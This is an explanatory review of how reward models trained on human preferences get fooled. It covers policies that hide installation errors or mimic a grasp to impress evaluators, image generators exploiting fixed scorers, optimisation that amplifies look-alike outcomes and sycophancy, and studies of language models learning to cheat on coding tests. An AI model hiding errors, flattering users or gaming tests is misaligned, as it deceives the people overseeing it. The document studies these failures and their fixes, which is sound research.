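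Lang and colleagues tested the belief-aware method on the CUDA example and on a similar one in which an assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which evaluators find annoying. They simulated the evaluator with a program that had known beliefs and gave exact choice probabilities. They tested two versions of each example. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the belief-aware method found it in three.

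The theory guarantees only two of the belief-aware method's successes, both in the NumPy example. The method failed in the first CUDA situation, where it still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the command that suppresses errors, so the feedback cannot rule out that the evaluator places a high value on successes with the command. The second CUDA situation has the same ambiguity, and the team attributed the correct result there to luck. The method can also do worse than standard training. The appendix describes a case in which standard training finds the best action, but some of the returns that fit the feedback under belief-aware training would favour a worse one.

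Writing down $B$ for a real task is a bigger obstacle, because it would need a probability for every possible course of events, and people don't think about the world in that much detail. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with features, which are general properties of behaviour such as whether the ball is in the hand. An evaluator believes each feature is present to some degree and likes or dislikes it to some degree. The perceived return is found by multiplying these two values for each feature and adding the results.

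Features can also remove ambiguity. If the return depends only on whether the hand holds the ball, the ambiguous picture has a perceived return of 0.8 and a believed feature strength of 0.8, so holding the ball must be worth 1. Hovering lacks the feature, so its return is 0. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity always disappears if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they see.

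However, the training software must be able to identify which features each clip really has. It could check in a simulator whether the hand holds the ball, but then a programmer could reward this directly and would not need evaluators. Lang and Forré recognise a version of this problem when they point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" would satisfy their definitions but be useless, since specifying that feature requires the answer that training is supposed to find. Their approach is therefore useful only where the features are easier to specify than the reward. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, which would work if the evaluators' concepts are weighted sums of those representations. They call this proposal preliminary and hope that later work will test it.

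### How much depends on the assumptions

The theory assumes that evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, an assumption the paper calls Boltzmann rationality. Filan found it hard to believe that people's error rates reflect their preferences so precisely, and Emmons agreed that the assumption was generous.

The generous assumption that people's answers are this informative does not weaken the results about failures. If a policy learns to mislead people who answer this informatively, messier answers are unlikely to stop it, and the gripper result holds for any rule that gives identical pictures identical answers. The repair depends more on the assumption, because it recovers the figure of 0.8 from a preference of 69%. If people chose the better-looking clip every time, the repair could not recover that figure.

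The repair also requires knowing what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues prove that a small mistake in $B$ causes only a small mistake in the returns, but this holds only when there is no ambiguity, and the guarantee weakens when different events lead to nearly the same beliefs. Evaluators also differ in their beliefs, so each might need a separate matrix. Researchers who know that their evaluators mistake hovering for grasping will probably change the view instead, as OpenAI did.

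The theorem also assumes that the learned return can be any function of a whole clip. The reward models that Christiano and colleagues used instead add up a score for each time step, so they may be unable to reproduce the perceived return exactly. Emmons suggested that this could sometimes help, because a policy might learn which states people value without also learning to impress them. In addition, the theorem describes the best possible policy after unlimited comparisons, but real training stops well before that.

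The last assumption is that the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced the clip. Lang and colleagues show that average perceived return equals average true return for an evaluator who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. An evaluator who knows that the robot always hovers won't mistake the picture for a grasp, and one who knows that it always tries to grasp can be sure that the same picture shows a real grasp. Hovering then earns its true return of 0, and attempting earns its true return of $s$.

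The team calls this case unrealistic, and the policy keeps changing while people label its clips. But the case suggests that telling evaluators how a policy has been behaving could help even if the images they see stay the same. Whether this would improve the policy depends on the reward model's input. If the input includes numbers from the simulator, the reward model could learn that the same image deserves a high score in some cases and a low score in others. If it includes only the evaluators' images, the reward model would have to average their answers, and hovering would again score as well as a real grasp.

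## When the reward model is fooled and a person would not be

A reward model can also give a high score to something that its own evaluators would reject on sight. Because the evaluators would judge it correctly, this error is much easier to fix than one they share. If the gripper's evaluators misread the picture, for example, asking them again would have produced the same wrong answer.

A reward model can be fooled when a person would not be for three reasons. The evaluators may have answered too few questions to show what they wanted. Something irrelevant, such as bright colour, may have been correlated with quality in the examples they compared. Or training may have led the policy to produce outputs unlike any they had judged. In practice, the three usually occur together.

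### Pong without new answers

In an early case, Christiano and colleagues report that when all the comparisons came from the start of training, a Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. A program that knew the real game score made the comparisons, so nobody could have misread a clip. The early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones, because an untrained player misses most balls.

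The team took some precautions against having too few labels. For each network in the ensemble, they held back a fraction of 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons for testing, and tuned the training so that the loss on these stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. This guards against networks memorising their examples. But the held-back clips show the same kind of behaviour as the others, so a network that does well on them may still misjudge behaviour that the policy hasn't yet produced.

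In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz and colleagues trained agents against frozen reward models. A frozen reward model can't be corrected, so it keeps overrating the same behavior for the rest of training.

### What a new answer changes

An invented example shows why fresh comparisons help. Suppose evaluators care only about image quality, and each point of quality is worth 2 points of reward. In every pair they compared, the better image was also more colourful, by as many points as it was better. A reward model with a weight of 2 on quality and 0 on colour fits their answers perfectly, but so does one with weights of 1 and 1, because the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, favours the second model.

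An image generator trained on this reward model learns to produce images with 3 more points of colour and 1 fewer point of quality. The reward model scores them 2 points higher than the old images, while the evaluators would score them 2 points lower.

An evaluator compares an old image with a new one and picks the old one. The reward model had given that choice a probability of 12%. A single training step with a step size of 0.5 changes the weight on quality to 1.44 and the weight on colour to −0.32, which raises the predicted probability to 92%. With enough answers to both the old and the new questions, only a weight of 2 on quality and 0 on colour fits the answers.

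The new comparison is so informative because the generator had produced outputs in which colour no longer went with quality. Training moves a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the policy's latest outputs are good ones to compare next. This works only if the evaluators can judge those outputs correctly.

### Image generators and fixed scorers

Most of the recent evidence comes from text-to-image generators. The generator is the policy, and the reward model is a network that scores each picture. Several public reward models, including PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and its successor HPSv3, learned from large collections of human comparisons. In the experiments below, the reward model stays fixed while the generator trains, so no new human comparisons correct its mistakes.

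Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward as the reward instead, the images more gradually became unnaturally dark.

The evidence for the collapse is a series of sample images, and the benchmark results are less dramatic. On the team's own test, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images match their prompts, training on HPSv2 lowered the generator's score from 61.3 to 58.8. But PickScore, ImageReward and a third scorer that measures beauty, none of which had served as a reward, all rated the trained generator slightly higher than the original. Either the tested images came from before the collapse, or these scorers overrate some of the same things as HPSv2. No people compared the generators,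 but five annotators checked 400 of Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini agreed with their majority 83% of the time.

Some failures, unlike garish colour, are visible only to someone who has read the prompt. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 and prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps, the model added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the picture still received a high HPSv3 score. They think such reward models overrate bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures centred on people. As in the colour example, these features can serve as shortcuts because attractive pictures often have them.

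How much harm the training did overall depends on the benchmark. With short prompts, the HPSv3-trained generator fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on one test of prompt-following but rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on another. Models judged the results of both tests.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a third kind of failure. Every reward tested produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that ran into each other, including a human body with a bear's head. The team trained the generator Janus-Pro on four rewards: a human-preference scorer from the HPS family, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a model that checks pictures against prompts, and the first two combined. Each reward mostly improved the measurements most similar to it. Training on HPS made pictures more vivid but less faithful to the prompt, and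 measurements in that run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle.

### Five million votes

Perhaps these scorers had too little data. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used a much larger dataset. They worked with Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote between pictures without knowing which generator made them, and trained their scorer on around 5 million of these votes, covering pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, the team randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation, which should make it harder for the scorer to rely on colour.

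When the generator FLUX.2-dev was trained on this scorer alone, the reward kept increasing while image quality levelled off and then declined. Even the best version from that run was not clearly better than the original generator, winning 51% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 42% of those judged by GPT-5.4. A second generator, Ideogram-4, did much worse, winning 27% and 29%, although its reward also included a bonus for legible text.

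More votes did help when Ban and colleagues combined the scorer with the other rewards described below. The trained generator beat the original 54% of the time with a scorer fitted to 10,000 comparisons, 61% with 100,000 or 500,000, and 64% with all of them. So a lack of labels explains part of the error. But voters choose between whole pictures, so missing objects and ignored instructions may decide too few votes for the scorer to learn much about them.

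People never voted on the generators trained on the scorer alone, so the evidence that these got worse comes from the two model judges and from sample images. The judges don't fully agree. Gemini preferred the generator trained on the Arena scorer to the one trained on PickScore (51% against 46%), while GPT-5.4 preferred the one trained on PickScore (52% against 42%). Each result comes from a single training run.

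### Checking scorers against human labels

Hong and colleagues compared scorers with people more directly. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators had labeled one as clean and the other as visibly flawed. A scorer that detected the flaws would score the clean picture higher.

| Scorer | What it measures | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
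|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | presence of requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | overall quality and match to the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | absence of visible flaws | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS's accuracy was barely above chance, and the beauty scorer's fell below it. ArtifactReward, explained below, is Hong and colleagues' own fix.

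This is good evidence that the scorers miss flaws that people notice, but it doesn't quite measure reward-model error, because the annotation records which picture has a flaw, not which one people prefer. Someone might knowingly choose a beautiful picture with a bent racket over a dull one without that flaw, and a preference scorer would then be right to rank the flawed picture higher. The object detector's many ties are also to be expected, because a duplicated limb doesn't change whether the requested object is there.

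### General models as judges

HPSv3 and the Arena scorer were trained on human choices between pictures. A general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also provide a reward by answering a question such as whether a picture follows its prompt. It does not need to be trained on human comparisons, so its errors do not come from shortcuts in them. Its scores may still reflect a different standard from the evaluators', or miss details they would notice.

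Kao and colleagues compared both kinds of reward with experts' choices on 1,000 pairs of pictures. The fitted scorer HPSv3 agreed with the experts on 59.4% of the pairs, as did Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, when it received both pictures together. When Qwen3-VL-8B rated one picture at a time, its agreement fell to 26.5%, mostly because it often gave both pictures in a pair the same rating. Counting each tie as half a correct answer raises that figure to 58.0%. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 70.8% when it received both pictures.

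None of these results is impressive, since guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of reward need different corrections. New comparisons can be used directly to train a fitted scorer, but for a general judge, someone has to use them to rewrite its instructions or decide how much weight to give each of its answers.

### Comparing pictures instead of adding up scores

Wang and colleagues blame part of the trouble on how training turns scores into updates. Their generator produces eight pictures for each prompt, and the algorithm, called GRPO, compares each picture's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

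$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The result is called the advantage, and a positive advantage makes pictures like this one more likely in future. Suppose a group of four pictures scores 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. Tiny differences, which may reflect only a quirk of the scorer, therefore change the generator as much as large ones. Wang and colleagues call this an *illusory advantage*.

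Their fix, Pref-GRPO, has a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in the group. Each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In their tests, images no longer drifted towards dark or oversaturated styles, and the prompt-matching score was 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores. When they reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the score fell only to 67.9. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

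Pref-GRPO's explanation is less convincing than its results. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Pref-GRPO puts these through the same formula. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however small the real differences between the pictures. Win rates do limit the effect of one unusually high score. With scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.330, the last picture would have an advantage of 1.73 using scores and 1.34 using win rates.

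One of the team's experiments separates the effects of the two changes. They kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, which greatly reduced the sample images' drift towards darkness but raised the prompt-matching score only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of the improvement to 69.5 came with the switch to a reward model that compares pictures directly. The choice of reward model is therefore at least as important as the formula, and a pairwise model with a consistent bias, such as one towards dark pictures, would presumably still pass it on to the policy.

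### Penalties for known faults

ArtifactReward is meant to catch flaws that the other rewards miss. It uses a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and its score is the probability the model assigns to "no". Hong and colleagues started with a one-line question and used software to rewrite it repeatedly, keeping the versions that best separated clean from flawed pictures in a set of about 200. The final version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. Hong and colleagues do not say whether those 200 pictures were separate from the test pairs in the table, so ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy on those pairs may be inflated.

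They then added this score to the existing rewards. With the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone had lowered the realism score from 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661 but lowered the beauty score from 0.653 to 0.582. With the smaller version, HPS training had already improved realism from 0.355 to 0.452, which doesn't fit the reward-hacking explanation as well, and ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.576. GPT-4o assigned all these scores, and other models judged the team's remaining benchmarks. No human evaluators judged the trained generators' pictures.

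A penalty of this kind is also a new reward, and the generator could learn to satisfy the judge instead of drawing properly. Ban and colleagues designed theirs to avoid that. They first examined 205 failures from a generator trained without penalties and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism where the prompt specified another style. They then used a vision-language model to check for these faults during further training. It detected drift towards photographic realism by comparing each picture with one that the original generator had made from the same prompt.

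When the fault detector finds a fault in a picture, the training code vetoes any positive preference reward. A faulty picture that scores 1.5 above average gets 0, and one that scores 0.5 below average stays at -0.5. A picture without the fault gets no bonus, so the generator gains nothing from passing the fault detector alone. The veto worked much better than adding the detector's output to the reward. In comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the generator trained with the Arena scorer beat the original 63% of the time with the veto and 53% with the added reward.

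But the veto did no better than having no penalty, which gave 64%. It seems to have replaced some faults with others. Gemini credited more of the vetoed generator's wins to clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, while the generator without penalties did especially well on composition and style.

### Writing the standard down

Rubrics replace a single score with a list of explicit rules. AutoRubric-T2I starts from only 256 human comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people might have preferred one picture to the other and turns the explanations into general rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then estimates the probability that each picture satisfies each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum:

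$$R = \sum_j w_j \, s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the probability for rule $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. The weights come from a regression on the human choices, much like fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The software looks for comparisons that the current rules get wrong, asks Gemini what is missing, and repeats this for ten rounds, keeping up to 20 rules.

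Qwen3-VL-8B, guided by these rules, agreed with the experts on 62.5% of the 1,000 pairs, slightly more than HPSv3's 59.4%. HPSv3 was still better at predicting choices from its own data, at 74.0% compared with 63.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Training with the rules as the reward produced scores of 71.6 and 62.7 on the two short-prompt tests, compared with 68.8 and 58.8 when HPSv3 was the reward. Using the rules takes 20 calls to the judge for each picture instead of one.

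Kao and colleagues also had 30 graduate students judge pictures for 20 prompts. For each prompt, the students chose the best of four pictures, one from the original generator and one from each of three generators trained on different rewards. They picked the rubric-trained generator's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four percentage points, is roughly what 600 independent choices would give. With only 20 prompts, the uncertainty about how the generator would do on other prompts is larger.

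The rules also show which qualities people favored in the comparisons. In one published set, fitted to HPSv3's data, realistic and sophisticated lighting has the highest weight (1.52), while including all the main subjects of the prompt has a weight of 0.10. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy when a picture is much more beautiful. So a rubric can contain the same preferences that caused HPSv3's errors, but a person can read the rules that express them and remove those rules.

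Ban and colleagues used a different kind of rubric, with a separate checklist for each prompt and a total of 182,000 yes-or-no questions for 10,000 prompts. A generator can exploit a checklist too. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preferences and a checklist drew the steam but also put a solid toy horse on the table, perhaps because the judge could recognise a solid toy more easily.

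The team therefore added questions about things that should not be in the picture. Using these questions for every prompt also removed harmless background detail and left one scene on a plain white background. Using them only when the user seemed to want the prompt followed strictly raised the win rate from 60% to 64%. A language model classified each prompt. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's answers, and their labels matched its answers 89.5% of the time.

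### Combining rewards and generators

Averaging several reward models protects against errors they don't share. The three networks in the 2017 ensemble learned from resamples of the same comparisons, so they could easily learn the same shortcut. Combining different kinds of reward should work better, but the gains have been partial. Wang and colleagues added CLIP, a measure of how well a picture matches its text, to HPSv2. This reduced but did not eliminate the oversaturation, and it raised the prompt-matching score from 58.8 to 61.8, barely above the untrained generator's 61.3. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, which was steadier than using either alone, but the pictures still looked unrealistic and had distorted objects, flaws that neither reward penalises.

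Ban and colleagues instead combined two finished generators by averaging the weight changes from the run without penalties and the run with the veto. The resulting generator beat the original 66% of the time, more often than either of the two did alone. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run gave 64%, which suggests that some of the gain came from combining runs with different rewards.

They then submitted two of their FLUX.2-dev generators to Arena's blind public vote. The original was rated 1133, the version trained without penalties 1190, and the averaged version 1202. Under the standard Elo formula, the total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. This is the strongest human evidence in the four studies that a repaired reward produces pictures people prefer. However, most of the gain came before the veto, and the last 12 points are within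 the margin of error, which is about 13 points for the final rating alone.

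## How optimisation makes misleading behaviour more common

An overrated pose or picture does little harm while it is rare. If a gripper stopped in front of the ball in one attempt out of ten and missed in most of the others, we wouldn't say the robot had learned this behaviour. But training makes high-scoring attempts more frequent, and for one common kind of training, a short formula gives how much more frequent they become.

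### Old probability times a reward factor

Training on a learned reward often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the policy as it stands before that training. The algorithm then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outcomes the new policy produces. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a small $\beta$ allows large changes for small gains in reward.

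The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $x$ is an outcome, $\pi_0(x)$ is its old probability, $r(x)$ is its score from the reward model, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all outcomes, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot help, so reward minus $\beta$ times the log of new over old probability must be the same for every outcome. Solving for the new probability gives the formula. The true return does not appear in it.

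Suppose a robot's initial policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, produces a look-alike in 10% and misses in 80%. These numbers are invented.

| | Reward | Initial policy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 10% | 29% | 73% |
| Look-alike | 0.8 | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Miss | 0.1 | 80% | 47% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.5, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 6.05 for a success, 4.95 for a look-alike and 1.22 for a miss. Multiplying these factors by the old probabilities gives 0.605, 0.495 and 0.977. Dividing each result by their total, 2.077, gives the percentages in the table.

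The share of look-alikes more than doubles, even though successes score higher. Look-alikes become more common at first because they score above the average, which is only 0.25 when most attempts are misses. The average rises as β falls, and the share of look-alikes grows until the average reaches their own score of 0.8. This happens near β = 0.2, where 35% of attempts are look-alikes and 57% are successes. The share of look-alikes then falls, but it doesn't return to its original 10% until about β = 0.045. Someone who tracked only the success rate would see it improve steadily as β fell.

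Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can reverse the direction of this change, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards.

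Shapira and his co-authors tested the rule with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no further training. In the robot example, keeping the best of eight attempts would give 57% successes, 26% look-alikes and 17% misses. The researchers first scored answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, answers that agreed with the false belief scored higher on average. As N grew, agreement with the false belief rose on those questions and fell on the others.

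### When the look-alike scores highest

If the look-alike scores 0.9 and a success 0.8, the first two rows of the table swap. At β = 0.1, 73% of attempts are look-alikes and 27% are successes. As optimisation strengthens, the rate of real success first rises from 10% to a peak of 35% near β = 0.2, because successes also score far above the misses they replace. Stronger optimisation then replaces successes with look-alikes, and the success rate falls towards zero while the reward continues to rise.

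This is the familiar pattern of over-optimisation. Something similar happened when Ban and colleagues trained an image generator on the Arena scorer, and its quality levelled off and then declined. A falling success rate is at least a warning, but the rate may not fall when the learned reward is slightly higher for real success than for behaviour that only looks successful.

### Why an easily found look-alike has a head start

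The formula multiplies each outcome's old probability, so an outcome that starts out common needs less reward to become dominant. Suppose a success starts at 1%, a look-alike at 20% and a miss at 79%, with the original rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy produces look-alikes 88% of the time and successes 12%. Starting out 20 times as common has the same effect as adding β × ln 20 to the reward. Here that is 0.30, three times the 0.1 gap between the two scores. Successes become more common than look-alikes only when β falls below about 0.033. If the two scores were equal, look-alikes would stay 20 times as common as successes however strong the optimisation became.

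Real training only approximates this optimum, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and some methods have no penalty tied to the initial policy, but a similar reweighting can still occur. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that each update of the natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm, multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of a step size times the action's advantage. The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average. These multiplications accumulate, so the starting probability continues to matter.

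The look-alike's head start shows up in a single step of the ordinary policy gradient. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a formula that adjusts each outcome in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example, that product is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.110 for the look-alike and 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065 for a success, so the look-alike's adjustment is about 17 times as large.

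Rare outcomes may also not occur at all, and the algorithm can't reinforce an attempt that the policy never made. If the algorithm collects 126 attempts before each round of updates, a success with a 1% chance per attempt will be missing from 28% of rounds, and one with a 0.1% chance will be missing from 88%.

Longer training can have the same effect as a lower β. Some methods periodically replace the reference in the penalty with the latest policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ complete rounds of this give the same optimum as one round with β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore produce the last column of the table. The equivalence was imperfect in the paper's experiments, where the two approaches reached similar learned rewards but resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward.

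Experiments with language models suggest that models can learn to cheat from a very small share of examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that when 1% of the worked examples in an earlier training stage cheated on the task's tests, the models learned the cheating and it resurfaced in later reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs on coding tasks, found that a model's initial tendency to cheat was not enough to predict when detectable cheating would begin. Chance and the training settings also mattered. For example, generating more answers to each prompt made cheating start sooner.

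### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

The best direct test of this mechanism with a visual reward is *CRITICHACK*, an October 2026 preprint by Luo, Xu and colleagues. They trained simulated robots with reward models that judge video frames, but measured the results from the simulator's record of positions and contacts. The reward models never received that record, so their errors could not affect the measurements.

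In the first task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The initial policy, trained on demonstrations without any reinforcement learning, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures.

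The main reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames and the written instruction. As a control, the team trained the same initial policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and the team tested every final policy on the same 512 random seeds. The table shows the changes from the initial policy in percentage points.

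| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's measure (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the control's increase of 1.6 points is compatible with no change, but Robometer's increase of 10.9 points is not. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the control runs. Three more training runs with each reward gave a similar result. Across all 16 runs, the smallest Robometer increase (7.4 points) was above the largest control increase (4.1 points). Only the reward differed, so the extra failures are hard to attribute to anything else.

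The problem also appears with RoboReward-8B, a separate model that rates the same frames from 1 to 5, so it isn't peculiar to Robometer. Unlike the main experiment, Robometer's published recipe penalises each time step and treats an attempt as finished once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of failures involving the wrong object passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

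The count of wrong-object failures leaves out successful attempts in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer. These made up about half of the extra successes across the eight Robometer runs, so the 27% success rate after training overstates how often the robot did only what the instruction asked.

The team also ran some of these policies on a real robot arm, a Franka Research 3, without further training, using a cabinet built to match the simulation. Each condition had 120 trials. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% with the Robometer policies and 10.0% with the control policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and 20.0% with the control policies. The difference in wrong-object failures between the Robometer and control policies is uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 25 points. But each of the three Robometer policies failed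 this way in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each of the three control policies.

### Where the extra failures came from

Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. The overall average was low because most failures accomplished little. Like the look-alike in the first example, wrong-object failures scored slightly below successes but far above the overall average.

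In a second set of training runs, most of the new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way, as the formula predicts. These runs used another cabinet layout and started from a different policy, which had already had some training with both reward models. The team compared attempts on the same random seed before and after five Robometer training runs. Of the attempts that had originally failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

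Luo and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the size of the changes. For each initial policy, they weighted its 512 attempts by $e^{r/\beta}$ and chose β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The first two rows below concern the policy trained only on demonstrations, and the last two concern the policy with earlier reward training. All figures are changes in percentage points. The measured values in the first two rows cover all eight training runs.

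| Reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong-object, predicted | Wrong-object, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| Simulator's measure | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Success classifier | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |

The success classifier in the last row is a simple logistic classifier that the team fitted to outcomes labelled by the simulator. It gave wrong-object failures a below-average score, and training on that score did not make these failures more common.

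The predictions are good for such a simple model, but they can't show in advance how large the changes will be, because choosing β required the reward gain from the finished training run. The prediction for success in the last row is also far off. Reweighting can only change how often the initial policy's existing kinds of attempts occur, while training a network can produce new behaviour.

The formula should hold almost exactly in a smaller experiment. The robot's policy turns random noise into movements, so the team froze the network and trained only a choice among 24 fixed noise sequences. The wrong drawer often scored higher than the right one. In one training run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same setup trained on the simulator's measure reached 54 successes and 1 wrong-object failure, so good sequences were available. A second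 training run had much the same result. This is the second kind of failure, in which the look-alike outscores success and strong optimisation makes success less common.

### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

The team could have fitted their explanation to the drawer results. The second task was a harder test of it because they fixed their predictions before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Stacking the decoy instead counted as a wrong-object failure.

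The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position and paid little attention to its colour. When the team swapped the two nearly identical red cubes, the share of stacks made from the first position in one scene went only from 74% to 78%. Robometer also favoured a position. These are its average scores for the initial policy's stacks when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target:

| | Cube taken from first position | Cube taken from second position |
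|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

With the target in the first position, stacking the decoy earned 0.67 and stacking the target 0.55, so the team predicted more wrong-object stacks. With the cubes swapped, stacking the target earned 0.73 and stacking the decoy 0.52, so they predicted no increase. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was near-red in some attempts and blue in others. Robometer gave the blue decoy very low scores. The policy used the same position preference with both decoys, so the team expected those low scores to turn it away from the second position altogether.

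All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, Robometer training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's record of real success eliminated them. In the other two, Robometer training reduced them from 18% to zero and raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping two cubes was enough to change whether the same reward model taught the policy the task or made it stack the wrong object more often.

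The test also shows how much the predictions depend on understanding the policy. In the second arrangement, the decoy's score of 0.52 was well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so the team would have wrongly predicted an increase if they had used the rule that worked for drawers. Instead, they compared decoy stacks only with target stacks, because they judged that the policy was choosing between two positions. The swapped cubes gave them good evidence for this, but with a more complicated policy it might be harder to tell which outcomes it is choosing between.

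### Putting the other objects back

Stopping training earlier does not solve the problem. In the second set of drawer experiments, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. A gentler policy update would have reduced some of the gain in success as well as the rise in failures.

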